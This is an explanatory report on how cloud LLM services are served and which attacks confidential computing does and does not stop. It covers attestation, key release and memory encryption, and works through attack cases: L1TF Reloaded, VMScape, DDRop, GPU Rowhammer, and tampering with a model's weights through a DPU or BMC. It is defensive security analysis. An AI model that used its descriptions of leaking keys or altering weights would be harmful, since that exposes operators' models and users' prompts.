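# Attacks on the hypervisor, orchestrator and control plane of cloud LLM services, and what confidential computing stops

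## How an LLM is served in the cloud and what confidential computing adds

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text. Its learned numbers, called weights, can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Few users own hardware that can run such a model, so most use one through a cloud service. The company that offers the service (the operator) often owns no data centre either, and rents servers and graphics processors (GPUs) from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The operator's weights and its users' conversations then pass through machines that the provider owns and management software that the provider can reconfigure.

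Cloud services routinely encrypt data on disk and on the network, but a processor normally has to work on decrypted inputs and weights. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for LLMs, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Confidential computing uses hardware to fill part of this gap. The processor keeps the memory of one program, or of a whole virtual machine, unreadable to the rest of the server. It also signs a statement of what software started in that memory, which a remote party can check before sending anything secret.

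### One prompt through a rented cluster

A rented cluster is a set of machines called nodes. Programs on these nodes run in containers, which package each program with the libraries it needs. A pod is the smallest group of containers that the cluster software places together on a node.

A user's prompt leaves their laptop or phone encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. According to *C8s*, a design for confidential clusters (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a load balancer or gateway at the edge of the cluster usually ends the TLS connection and forwards the request inward. The prompt is then plain text in the gateway's memory, and it stays plain text on the internal network unless the operator has set up a second layer of encryption.

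Next a router picks a pod. Many LLM prompts begin with the same text, such as the operator's standing instructions or the earlier turns of a chat, and a pod that has already processed that text can reuse the work. Kubernetes' *Gateway API Inference Extension*, an add-on to the dominant cluster software, therefore defines an "endpoint picker" that considers what each pod has cached, whereas an ordinary website can spread requests evenly. So the router too may handle the text of prompts, or at least a record of which pods received which opening text.

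Inside the pod runs an inference engine. vLLM is a widely used one, and vLLM's *Architecture Overview* divides the work among several processes:

- An API server process receives the request and tokenizes it on the CPU, that is, it cuts the text into fragments and replaces each with a number. Anyone with the tokenizer can reverse this, so tokens need the same protection as text.
- An engine core process schedules requests and manages the cache.
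- One worker process per GPU loads the weights and runs the model.

A model split over four GPUs in one server therefore needs six processes. Larger deployments add a layer to spread the model over many servers. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) built such a service on the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, partly for users at the UK's AI Security Institute, and describe it in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*. The service runs on Kubernetes, with vLLM as the engine and Ray distributing the work.

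The GPU first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. It then produces the reply one token at a time, each depending on everything before it, in a phase called decoding. To avoid repeating calculations, the engine keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far (the "keys" and "values" of the model's attention mechanism). *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the cache's size at tens of gigabytes per session for long documents and conversations. GPU memory is scarce, so some engines move the cache of an idle conversation into the server's ordinary memory and fetch it when the user returns. The cache is as sensitive as the prompt, because attacks cited in the survey can reconstruct a user's input from the cached values alone.

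When a pod starts, it fetches the model's weights from cloud storage or an attached disk, passes them through CPU memory and loads them onto the GPUs, where they stay for as long as the pod runs. vLLM gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes. Sixteen 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold them, with roughly 50 gigabytes on each.

As each token of the reply comes off the GPU, the engine turns it back into text and streams it out through the gateway, which encrypts it again for the user. On an ordinary cluster, without confidential computing, the exposure looks like this:

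| Component | Who usually administers it | What lies there unencrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or load balancer | Operator's platform team, or the cloud provider | Prompt and reply |
| Router | Operator's application team, or the cloud provider | Prompt, or a record of cached prompt beginnings |
| Pod, CPU side | Operator | Prompt, tokens and reply; weights during loading; KV cache of idle conversations |
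| Pod, GPU side | Operator; the provider owns the hardware | Tokens, weights, active KV cache |
| Model store | Operator, in an account with the provider | Weights, unless the operator encrypted them before upload |
| Physical server and hypervisor | Cloud provider | Whatever its virtual machines hold in memory |

The second column varies between companies. NVIDIA's *Gateway API Routing Architecture* assigns the gateway to a platform or application team and the routing rules to the application team. Google Cloud's *About GKE Inference Gateway powered by llm-d* describes a gateway that reports request rates, latencies and errors to Google's monitoring and logging services. These metrics contain no prompts, but collecting them puts a provider-run service close to the point where prompts are unencrypted.

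### The hypervisor and the orchestrator

A rented server is usually a virtual machine (VM). The host is the physical server, including its firmware, operating system and hypervisor. The hypervisor is software that creates VMs and divides processor time, memory and devices among them. Each VM, or guest, runs its own operating system as if it had the hardware to itself.

Whoever controls the hypervisor can read or change any page of an ordinary guest's memory, or freeze the guest and save a full copy, without leaving a trace inside it. This is possible because the hypervisor controls the last step of address translation. A program in the guest uses virtual addresses, which the guest's operating system translates into what it treats as physical addresses. The hypervisor's tables then translate those into locations on the real memory chips. An attacker with this access doesn't need a password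 to the gateway or the model store, because their contents pass through memory.

The orchestrator, usually Kubernetes, runs above the virtual machines and starts, places, restarts and connects programs across the cluster. The operator submits a description of what should run, such as four copies of a container with one GPU each. The API server accepts the description and records it in a database called etcd, which holds all of the API server's data, according to the Kubernetes documentation. On an ordinary cluster, that data includes the passwords and keys that pods (groups of one or more containers) need. The scheduler assigns each unassigned pod to a suitable machine, called a node. An agent on that node, the kubelet, starts the containers and keeps them running.

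The API server, scheduler and etcd form the cluster control plane. Its administrators decide which programs run next to which data, and they can replace one program with another without touching the hypervisor. On managed services such as Amazon's EKS, Google's GKE and Microsoft's AKS, the provider runs these components and the customer cannot inspect them.

The cloud control plane is a separate set of interfaces that the provider runs for managing accounts, permissions, machines and encryption keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider may bar its own staff from logging in to customers' machines but still keep these interfaces, through which somebody can shut services down, duplicate them or change their security policy.

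### Confidential virtual machines

Operating systems traditionally trust the hardware and firmware beneath them. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao in the Linux kernel's documentation, adds the host as a possible attacker. The host runs on the same physical machine as the guest and controls the guest's communication with most of the hardware. The threat model does not assume that providers are malicious, but host software is large and has many possible flaws, so a guest is safer if its security does not depend on all of it.

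AMD and Intel both sell server processors that shield a whole virtual machine in this way, AMD with SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel with TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). The first version of AMD's technology, in 2016, encrypted a guest's memory, and the second, in 2017, also encrypted the processor's register contents whenever control passed to the hypervisor. For both versions, AMD assumed that the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable" (AMD, 2020). For SEV-SNP, it assumes that the hypervisor is actively hostile and works with other hostile software on the machine.

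The first protection is memory encryption. Each confidential VM has its own key, which the hardware generates and software cannot read, and the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips. Intel (2025), in a technical paper on memory protection, states that data inside the chip, including its caches, remains plain text. Access rules in the processor therefore have to protect that data.

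When the host tries to read encrypted memory on an AMD machine, it gets the ciphertext. AMD acknowledges that the same plaintext at the same location always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so the host can notice when a value changes back to an earlier one. Intel's hardware returns a fixed pattern instead, to prevent this kind of observation.

Even when memory is encrypted, a host without the key could tamper with it by saving an encrypted page and putting the old version back later, or by swapping two pages. AMD's rule is that a guest reading a private page must get either the value it last wrote there or an error. To enforce this, the processor keeps a table with one entry for each four-kilobyte page of memory that guests may use. Each entry records the page's owner (the hypervisor, a particular guest or AMD's security processor) and the guest address at which the page belongs. The processor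 checks the table on every write and whenever a guest accesses its private pages, and refuses the access if the owner or address does not match. Hypervisor reads skip the check because they return only ciphertext.

The hypervisor still assigns memory, so it can still try to assign a second physical page to an address that the guest already uses. A newly assigned page starts out unvalidated, and only the guest can execute the instruction that validates it. If the guest's software validates each address only once, the hypervisor cannot swap the page unnoticed.

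Intel gives much of this work to the TDX module, software that Intel writes and signs. The module runs in a reserved range of memory that neither the hypervisor nor any device can reach. The hypervisor has to call the module to create, run or delete a confidential VM. The module also manages the address tables for private memory and a record that ties each page to one guest at one address. A mark on every line of memory shows whether it belongs to a confidential VM. Some Intel chips can also store a 28-bit checksum with each line, and a failed check ends the affected guest.

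A guest cannot keep all of its memory private, because network packets and disk blocks have to reach devices that the host controls. On both makes of processor, the guest marks some pages as shared, and the host can read and alter those pages. If programs in a confidential VM write prompts to an unencrypted disk, the host can read them. AMD therefore tells customers to encrypt their own network traffic and disks.

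NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a matching confidential-computing mode for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. This mode isolates the GPU's memory from the host and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM. The GPU signs its own attestation report, which a verifier can check together with the VM's.

### Measurement and the signed report

The host loads the guest's first software, and it could load something else. Hardware does not prevent this. It makes the substitution visible, by computing a cryptographic hash, called the measurement, over everything that enters the guest's memory at launch. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives the rule in slightly simplified form. For each page the security processor updates a running digest LD:

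LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

The bars mean that the three items are joined end to end, and the metadata include details such as the page type. Because each digest goes into the next, changing one byte or the order of the pages changes the final value. The guest's owner can calculate the expected value in advance from the software image.

Launch measurement covers only what is in memory at launch, so the digest does not change if the guest later downloads a program. TDX has extra registers in which the guest's own software can record what it loads while running, but these records are only as reliable as the software that writes them.

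The processor issues a signed report on request. AMD's report contains the measurement, the guest's policy (for example, whether the host may use debugging commands on it), the firmware versions, a chip identifier and 64 bytes that the guest can fill with any data. The chip derives its signing key from the firmware versions and a secret unique to the chip, and AMD certifies that key. The key therefore changes with the firmware version, and a verifier can refuse chips that still run a version with a known vulnerability. Intel achieves a similar result with a small protected program on the same machine, which turns the processor's report into a signed "quote". Intel replaces the signing key when an update fixes a vulnerability.

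The guest generates a key pair in its private memory and puts a hash of the public key into the report's 64 free bytes. A verifier who encrypts a message with that public key can count on only this guest being able to read it. Without the hash, an attacker could show the verifier a report from a healthy virtual machine and then receive the secrets on another machine. Attestation means checking such a report before trusting the machine, and key release means handing over a decryption key only after the check has passed.

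### A worked example

Suppose a model owner wants to serve its weights from a rented machine, following the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, but an intruder has taken over the host, including the hypervisor. The host still carries out every command and nothing crashes, while the intruder watches and occasionally tries a substitution.

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key and uploads the result to cloud storage. It then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves a key service. That service may belong to the cloud provider or run on a machine of the owner's elsewhere. The intruder can see how large the encrypted file is and can keep a copy, in the hope of obtaining the key in some later year.

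2. The host starts a confidential VM from the owner's image. The intruder can read the whole image, which is why it should contain only a program for loading and running models and no secrets. The intruder can also add a line that copies the weights out. The VM will start all the same, but with a different measurement.

3. The guest generates its key pair and asks the security processor for a report. The request travels through the hypervisor, encrypted with a key that guest and firmware have shared since launch. The guest then sends the report and the public key to the key service over the host's network, inside a TLS connection. The intruder can delay or drop the message. A substituted public key would not match the hash in the report. An old report from a genuine machine would bring back a reply that only that machine's private key can open.

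4. The key service checks the signature up to the manufacturer's root certificate, compares the measurement with the expected one, and makes sure that the firmware is recent and debugging is off. It decrypts the data key, encrypts it again for the guest's public key and sends it. The intruder sees a short encrypted message pass and can guess what it was.

5. The guest fetches the encrypted weights through shared pages, copies them into private memory, decrypts them and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link. If the intruder dumps the guest's memory at this moment, the result is ciphertext on an AMD machine and constant filler on an Intel one. The amount of data and the time of the transfer are still visible.

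6. A prompt arrives, and the outcome depends on where its encryption ends. If a gateway outside the confidential VM ends the TLS connection, whoever controls that gateway reads the prompt, although the weights remain safe. If the user's software checks the guest's report and encrypts the prompt for the guest's key, the host handles only ciphertext. It can still observe the length and timing of the messages.

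The protection of the weights depends on the fourth step. If the release policy accepts a VM in debug mode, or an outdated image with a known flaw, the intruder can start such a VM, present a valid report and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of the second case, which they call "bring your own vulnerable enclave", and advise owners to revoke key access for every image they retire.

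### What the vendors promise and exclude

Confidential computing is meant to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data in use. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that in a complete LLM deployment, nobody with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre should be able to see weights, model keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control". AMD's white paper cautions on its first page that it describes goals the company strove for, and that finished products may fall short of them.

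Every vendor deliberately excludes availability from its confidential computing guarantees. A provider must be able to reclaim a machine from a guest that misbehaves or stops paying, so the hypervisor can still pause a guest, deny it resources or never run it. Intel states explicitly that TDX is not designed to protect a guest against denial of service by the hypervisor.

Side channels are a more troubling exclusion, because they can expose the secrets that confidential computing is meant to protect. A side channel leaks information through timing, memory access patterns or shared hardware, without anyone reading the data itself. Singh, presenting SEV-SNP for AMD, says it does not stop attacks through shared caches or page faults. In its 2020 paper, AMD leaves it to programmers to write sensitive code so that its access patterns reveal nothing. It also plays down attacks that identify which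 program a guest is running, arguing that a customer's data are usually more sensitive than the choice of software. That is sensible for a database, but an LLM operator has to worry about access patterns that depend on the data. Google's review of TDX 1.5 excluded leaks of memory access patterns "despite the known risk". Reshetova and Bilbao, however, include side channels among the threats a Linux guest must defend against.

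Confidential computing protects partly against physical attacks. Memory encryption stops a thief who removes the memory chips from reading them elsewhere. AMD promises no protection against someone who manipulates the memory connections of a running server, while Intel claims some protection but excludes the replay of old memory contents. In its notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD said it planned no fix for an attack that requires privileged access and physical access to the motherboard, because the attack fell outside its published threat model. Cloud customers therefore distrust the provider as operator of the hypervisor but trust the same company to secure the building, as Asad and colleagues spell out for their own system.

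The last exclusion is the guest's own software. Everything inside the confidential VM belongs to its trusted base, meaning all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. In an LLM service, this includes the guest's operating system, the inference engine and the libraries they load. If a crafted prompt exploits a bug in the engine, the attacker's code runs inside the protected memory, where it can reach the weights and the hardware shields it from the host like everything else there. NVIDIA also excludes a malicious guest image, an application that writes prompts to its own logs, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

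## The attacks sorted by layer, attacker and target

An attacker can steal model weights by sending a crafted prompt that exploits the inference engine or by using the hypervisor to copy memory, but confidential computing helps only against the hypervisor attack. The layer where an attack enters, where the attacker starts from, and what the attacker wants therefore all matter.

An LLM service has five layers to attack:

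- Firmware and hardware: the processors, memory chips and GPUs, plus two small computers that many cloud servers contain. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators restart or reinstall a server from afar. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, which handles network and storage traffic for the host.
- Hypervisor, including the host programs that imitate disks and network cards for virtual machines.
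- Cluster control plane, meaning the command components of Kubernetes.
- Cloud control plane, meaning the provider's account, machine and key interfaces.
- Serving layer, from the gateway to the model store.

On an ordinary server, an attacker who controls one layer can usually control everything above it. Malicious firmware can alter the hypervisor, and the hypervisor can read the guest. With confidential computing, control of the host no longer gives control of the guest. The two control planes are harder to place in this stack because their power comes from the commands they issue.

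The attackers differ in what they hold at the outset:

- A neighbouring tenant is another customer, who rents a VM on the same server or uses the same LLM service. An account is enough.
- An outsider with stolen credentials has the rights of whoever lost them.
- A malicious or compromised administrator works for the cloud provider or for the operator. In the compromised case an intruder acts through an honest employee's access, and the hardware cannot tell the difference.
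- A person with physical access can open the server: a technician, say, or someone who handled it before delivery.

An attacker can move from one position to another. For example, a tenant who breaks out of a VM into the host gains a provider administrator's powers over that server, so the victim needs the same defence against either attacker.

Some attacks target secrets, which are either prompts (with the replies and the KV cache) or model weights. A prompt may take up a few kilobytes and a large model hundreds of gigabytes, so an attacker who can only leak data slowly will look for the weights' decryption key rather than the weights themselves. Other attacks target the correctness of outputs, making the service give wrong answers while it keeps running, or target availability by stopping the service.

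### Four verdicts

The verdicts below assume that the operator runs the model in a genuine confidential VM, with debugging switched off and current firmware. They do not assume that the GPU is in confidential mode, which is a separate setting.

- Stopped: the hardware blocks the attack, and nobody has to do anything more.
- Stopped only if someone makes a named check: the hardware offers evidence or a protective setting, but a person or program has to verify it, as a key service does when it compares measurements.
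- Not stopped: the attack comes in by a route that the confidential VM has to leave open, or never touches the VM at all.
- Outside the threat model: the attack strikes the protected machine by a route that the vendors exclude in writing. It may or may not work on a given chip, but the vendor has promised nothing.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, before the VM receives the model's decryption keys. A successful check therefore verifies only the system's state at startup. After that, the operator relies on the hardware to keep others out.

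In the table, "open" marks a verdict on which the evidence or the experts conflict, or which turns on details of the design.

| Attack | Layer | Typical attacker | Target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host reads or copies a guest's memory | Hypervisor | Provider's administrator | Prompts, weights | Stopped |
| Tenant escapes to the host and reads a neighbour's memory | Hypervisor | Neighbouring tenant | Prompts, weights | Stopped |
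| Tenant leaks secrets from host software through speculative execution | Hypervisor | Neighbouring tenant | Keys to prompts and weights | Stopped only if the operator checks that the keys stay inside the guest |
| Host starts an altered image | Hypervisor | Provider's administrator | Prompts, weights, outputs | Stopped only if the key service compares the measurement |
| Host interferes with a running confidential VM by software | Hypervisor | Provider's administrator | Prompts, weights, outputs | Open |
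| Host observes access patterns, timing and message sizes | Hypervisor | Provider's administrator | Prompts | Open |
| BMC or DPU rewrites weights in memory | Firmware and hardware | Outsider with stolen credentials | Outputs | Stopped only if the operator checks the GPU's report as well as the VM's |
| Tenant flips bits in GPU memory | Firmware and hardware | Neighbouring tenant | Outputs | Open |
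| Device on the memory bus tampers with data | Firmware and hardware | Person with physical access | Prompts, weights, outputs | Outside the threat model |
| Pod breaks out of its container and takes over the node | Cluster control plane | Neighbouring tenant | Prompts, weights | Stopped only if the operator checks that each pod has its own confidential VM |
| Control plane swaps or reconnects programs | Cluster control plane | Operator's or provider's administrator | Prompts, weights, outputs | Open |
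| Account holder copies a disk | Cloud control plane | Outsider with stolen credentials | Weights, stored prompts | Stopped only if the operator checks that the guest encrypts the disk and the account cannot fetch the key |
| Account holder rewrites the key-release policy | Cloud control plane | Outsider with stolen credentials | Weights | Open |
| Intruder reads traffic at the gateway | Serving layer | Outsider with stolen credentials | Prompts | Stopped only if the user's software checks the guest's report and encrypts for that guest |
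| Crafted request exploits the inference engine | Serving layer | Another user of the service | Prompts, weights, outputs | Not stopped |
| Host or control plane halts the service | Any | Any | Availability | Outside the threat model |

Recent work affects two of the hardware rows. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a small circuit board that sits between a server and its memory and drops selected writes. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly. The attack interferes with protected VMs on AMD and Intel machines, and on Intel's TDX the team also forged attestation reports. Intel excludes the replay of old memory contents from its guarantees, so the verdict stays "outside the threat model", but customers who rely on those reports are still exposed.

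The GPU row concerns Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighboring rows. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the GPUHammer attack flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Flipping a single bit in the exponent of a model weight can do a lot of damage. In the common 16-bit number format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. NVIDIA's standard advice was to switch on error-correcting memory, but Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reported that GPUThor, a newer attack on workstation GPUs, casts doubt on that remedy.

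For clusters, NVIDIA recommends Kata Containers, which runs each Kubernetes pod in its own small VM, along with policies that restrict which requests the untrusted infrastructure can make to the guest. A hostile pod that breaks out of its container is then still inside a VM that holds no other pods. If the whole node is one confidential VM running many pods, the hardware does not protect the pods from one another.

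### Reading and copying a guest's memory

Providers take memory snapshots for legitimate reasons, such as moving a running VM to another server before maintenance. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can also take a snapshot and search it later on their own computer.

The copy contains prompts, replies, idle KV caches and the private key for the server's encrypted connections. It may lack the weights if they have already moved to the GPU, but it may still contain the password to the model store or the key that decrypts the model. Either would let the attacker get the weights later.

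The host can also change a running program's instructions in memory. Changing a few could make the inference engine send a copy of every prompt elsewhere, or switch off a filter on the model's replies. The files on disk would stay intact, so inspecting the disk later would not reveal the change.

The memory encryption and access rules of a confidential VM stop an attacker on the host from reading or writing the VM's memory. An encrypted copy saved for later is of little use, because the key never leaves the hardware and does not outlast the VM. The protection also means that the provider can no longer move the VM just by copying its memory, and needs help from trusted firmware or a trusted helper program.

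"Stopped" applies only to private memory, not to a crash dump or log that the guest writes to an unencrypted disk. An attacker with the right stolen credentials can snapshot that disk without access to the hypervisor, because cloud providers offer snapshots as a routine function of the customer's account.

The case for this verdict is relatively strong because it depends on the basic function of the hardware. A host that wants the data has to find a subtler method than reading memory, and the table does not settle whether such methods exist.

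### Tenants who cross the hypervisor

Most customers have more reason to worry about another tenant on the same server than about their provider's staff. That tenant can reach a customer's workload in two ways.

One is a bug in the host software. A hypervisor imitates disks, network cards and other devices, and its code for doing so must process whatever a guest sends. If a malformed request makes that code overwrite its own memory, the guest may be able to run instructions on the host. On an ordinary server, the attacker can then do everything described above to the other guests. Confidential VMs offer their clearest benefit against this attack. A tenant who escapes has the powers of a hostile host but sees the same ciphertext, so one bug in a large body of host code no longer exposes every customer's data. The attacker can still pause or shut down the other guests.

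The other way leaves the host software running normally and leaks data out of it. Processors save time through speculative execution, in which they predict what a program will do next, start on it and discard the work if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces in the caches, and an attacker can recover data from those traces by timing memory accesses. Spectre, public since 2018, is the best-known family of such attacks. Two pieces of research in 2025 weakened the usual case against taking them seriously, which is that they leak slowly and unreliably and work only for someone who shares a processor with the victim. VUSec, a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, set out to test that case.

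#### L1TF Reloaded

VUSec's attack combines two flaws that are nearly harmless on their own once a provider has taken standard precautions. L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) affects older Intel processors and lets a guest read data from the L1 cache, each processor core's small store of recently used data. Providers responded by clearing that cache and restricting which guests may share a core, so an attacker had nothing useful left to read. The second flaw, half-Spectre, is a piece of hypervisor code that a guest can cause to speculatively load data from an address the guest chooses. This brings the data into the cache but doesn't give the guest a way to read it.

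The attack uses half-Spectre to fetch the data and then L1TF to read it. The attacker's guest triggers the vulnerable code with a hypercall, an ordinary request to the hypervisor. The attacker can locate any piece of the victim's data by following the host's memory tables and then the victim's.

On Google Cloud, the team needed only hours to identify the other VMs on the host, list the processes inside a victim VM, and extract the private key of its nginx web server. They presented the attack at WHY2025, a hacker camp in the Netherlands, and stressed that they never interacted with the victim and had no detailed knowledge of the host or guest. Web services often use nginx to receive incoming requests. An attacker who has the server's private key and can redirect traffic could impersonate the gateway of an LLM service and collect prompts.

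The team rented whole servers for the experiments so that no real customer was at risk, according to CyberScoop. The result was much milder on Amazon's cloud, where the attack leaked only non-sensitive host data. Amazon, which had sponsored part of the work, said the attack did not affect its customers' guest data on its Nitro system. Google paid a bounty of more than $150,000, the highest its cloud programme has ever paid. Both companies have patched the flaw.

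A confidential VM would have been safe from this attack because Intel's processors with TDX are too new to have the L1TF flaw, and AMD's never had it. Memory encryption would not have helped, since L1TF reads the cache, which that encryption does not cover. In 2018 researchers used L1TF to extract secrets from SGX, Intel's earlier technology for shielding a single program. A similar flaw in a newer chip could put confidential VMs at risk.

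#### VMScape

VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich, exploits the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instruction a program will jump to next. A program can train the predictor so that another program briefly jumps to the wrong place and leaves traces of its secrets in the cache. Processor makers had separated the predictions of guests from those of the host's kernel, but had not fully separated them from those of ordinary programs on the host, such as QEMU, which emulates devices for many Linux-based hypervisors.

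OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the attack leaks 32 bytes per second and takes about 18 minutes to extract a disk encryption key. Reading the key takes only about a second at that rate, so most of the time is spent finding it. Copying the 810 gigabytes of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 800 years. An attacker would therefore use VMScape to steal a credential or the key to a model, and the low leak rate protects the operator only if the attacker can't reach either one.

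The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page lists AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations, including some recent ones, as affected. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) points to existing mitigations and to joint work with Linux developers on applying them. Linux mitigates the attack by clearing the branch predictor after a guest runs and before QEMU resumes.

Confidential VMs do run on affected AMD chips, but whether they protect a secret depends on where it is stored. QEMU belongs to the host and cannot read a confidential VM's private pages, so a guest that attacks QEMU can obtain only data that QEMU can read. That includes the disk encryption key if the host encrypts the disk for the customer, because the key is then in QEMU's memory. If the confidential VM encrypts its own disk, the key stays in its private memory.

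The same reasoning applies to a variant in the kernel documentation, in which a program inside a guest uses QEMU to spy on that guest's kernel. On a shared Kubernetes node, the program could be a hostile pod. The attack can work on an ordinary VM, where QEMU has access to all of the guest's memory, but not on a confidential VM. OffSeq's *VMScape attack* lists AMD SEV and Intel TDX among the mitigations, which fits the argument from the design but is a recommendation, not an experimental result.

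How much either attack threatens an LLM service depends on the machine it targets. A VM with eight large GPUs usually fills a whole server, so no other customer's VM runs beside it. Gateways, routers and key services run on small VMs that share servers with other customers, and they hold secrets short enough to leak.

### Changing a model while it runs

On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration in which an attacker alters a model's answers through the server's hardware. The test ran on an NVIDIA platform, and Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names NVIDIA as its partner in the work.

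*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish news report, describes an attack in which researchers remotely altered a model's weights. The attack requires access to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory.

何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reported that the altered model gave higher odds that China would invade Taiwan and advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care. The change took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's report on the further possibility that a coding model could be slightly biased towards insecure code, such as weaker checks of security certificates.

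An operator who verifies the signature on a weights file would not notice any of this, because the file is genuine and the change comes after the check. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this "an integrity gap" between the model that the operator loaded and the one producing the answers. Launch measurement would not detect the change either, because the VM's digest would be correct before and after the attack.

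Protection has to come from access control during operation. Neither 何 nor Kalaycı mentions whether the model ran in a confidential VM or whether the GPU was in confidential mode, so the demonstration is not evidence that confidential computing fails or that it holds against this attack.

The design of confidential VMs suggests that they would have stopped a DPU from overwriting weights in the VM's memory. AMD's ownership table applies to writes by devices as well as by the hypervisor, and Intel keeps devices out of a guest's private memory unless the guest has accepted them. Weights on the GPU have this protection only if the GPU's own confidential mode is on, which is why the table in this report requires checking both the CPU's and the GPU's attestation reports.

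According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this path. This hardly contradicts Eclypsium, whose attack works only when security settings are off. Eclypsium also acknowledges that such controls are only as effective as their configuration. The two disagree about how often real data centres leave the settings off, which the demonstration doesn't show.

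Access to a BMC, at least, is plausible. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in BMCs from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and other makers, and its scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The 86,000 figure covers all kinds of servers, and AI servers may be better or worse protected than the rest.

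Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Eclypsium sells a product that checks the firmware of AI infrastructure, and in December 2025 it joined NVIDIA's Inception programme for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA has introduced a security platform that it says will guard against hardware attacks. Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible, which supports the claim that the attack works under the stated conditions.

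## Three views on whom an LLM operator must trust

A company that runs an LLM on rented servers has to trust somebody. It depends at least on the makers of its processors, and usually on a cloud provider as well. Several attacks lack a settled verdict partly because experts disagree about which of these parties deserve that trust. Their positions fall into three groups:

- The hardware view: trust the chip makers and check the signed reports that their processors issue. The people who run the infrastructure then don't need to be trustworthy.
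- The separation view: attestation misses whatever customers share, so give each customer its own machine and its own cluster control plane.
- The audit view: choose a provider worth trusting, restrict what its staff can do, and have outsiders check the restrictions.

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different attackers. Supporters of the hardware view worry about insiders at the provider, while supporters of the separation view worry mostly about other customers on the same infrastructure. Auditing, the safeguard favored by the audit view, works best against a single rogue employee and less well against a provider that is itself hostile.

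### The hardware view

Model owners rely on licences that restrict who may use their weights. Cloud providers publish compliance certificates and limit their employees' access rights. Asad and colleagues object that these measures don't stop a cloud engineer who already has access to the hypervisor, or a Kubernetes administrator with valid credentials. A contract may entitle the owner to damages after a theft, but it can't recover the weights. A processor that prevents the host from reading a guest's memory does so even if the engineer is bribed or has a password stolen.

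Vendors can also change their promises. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, mentions reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its data retention policy. A vendor's retention policy matters much less if the vendor cannot read prompts.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a broader distrust, in which the model owner, the user and the service provider each treat the other two as possible attackers. They also assume that an attacker controls every machine and network outside the protected environment. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls this three-way conflict a "Trust Dilemma". The design also benefits the provider, which can show customers that it has no way to read their data.

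Asad and colleagues also distrust staff at the company offering the service, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on how well that company protects its administrator accounts. They still trust the chip makers, the code inside the confidential VM, the service that checks attestation reports, and whoever houses the machines.

If the model owner alone builds the VM image, users can't tell whether it contains code that saves their prompts, and the owner has the same worry about the weights if the provider builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code and confirm that the running program matches it. A reproducible build lets them check the match, because anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, and so the same measurement.

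*OpenPcc* (2026) adds that the company running a service must not also vouch for the hardware. The paper compares six earlier designs, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests from Apple devices. Apple encrypts each request for the server that will handle it, deletes the data afterwards and hides the user's identity from that server. But Apple also designs and certifies the chips, so outsiders have no independent protection if someone inside Apple subverts the hardware. The paper's text criticizes Google's Private AI Compute for the same reason, although the grading table gives Google full marks on this point.

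With processors from Intel or AMD and GPUs from NVIDIA, the chip makers and the service provider are different companies. OpenPcc describes a prototype on such hardware that served a small model, Llama-3 8B. Its software increased the GPU's computing time per request by less than 10%, not counting the overhead of the confidential hardware itself. Computing on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the chip makers too, but the paper puts one such system, THOR, at about 0.2 tokens per second. At that speed, a 400-token reply would take more than half an hour.

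The hardware view needs all of these premises:

- Insiders, and intruders with insiders' access, are a serious enough danger to justify the effort.
- The processor's isolation holds against hostile software on the host, or the chip maker repairs it soon after someone finds a hole.
- The user or the key service checks the attestation report and knows which measurement to expect.
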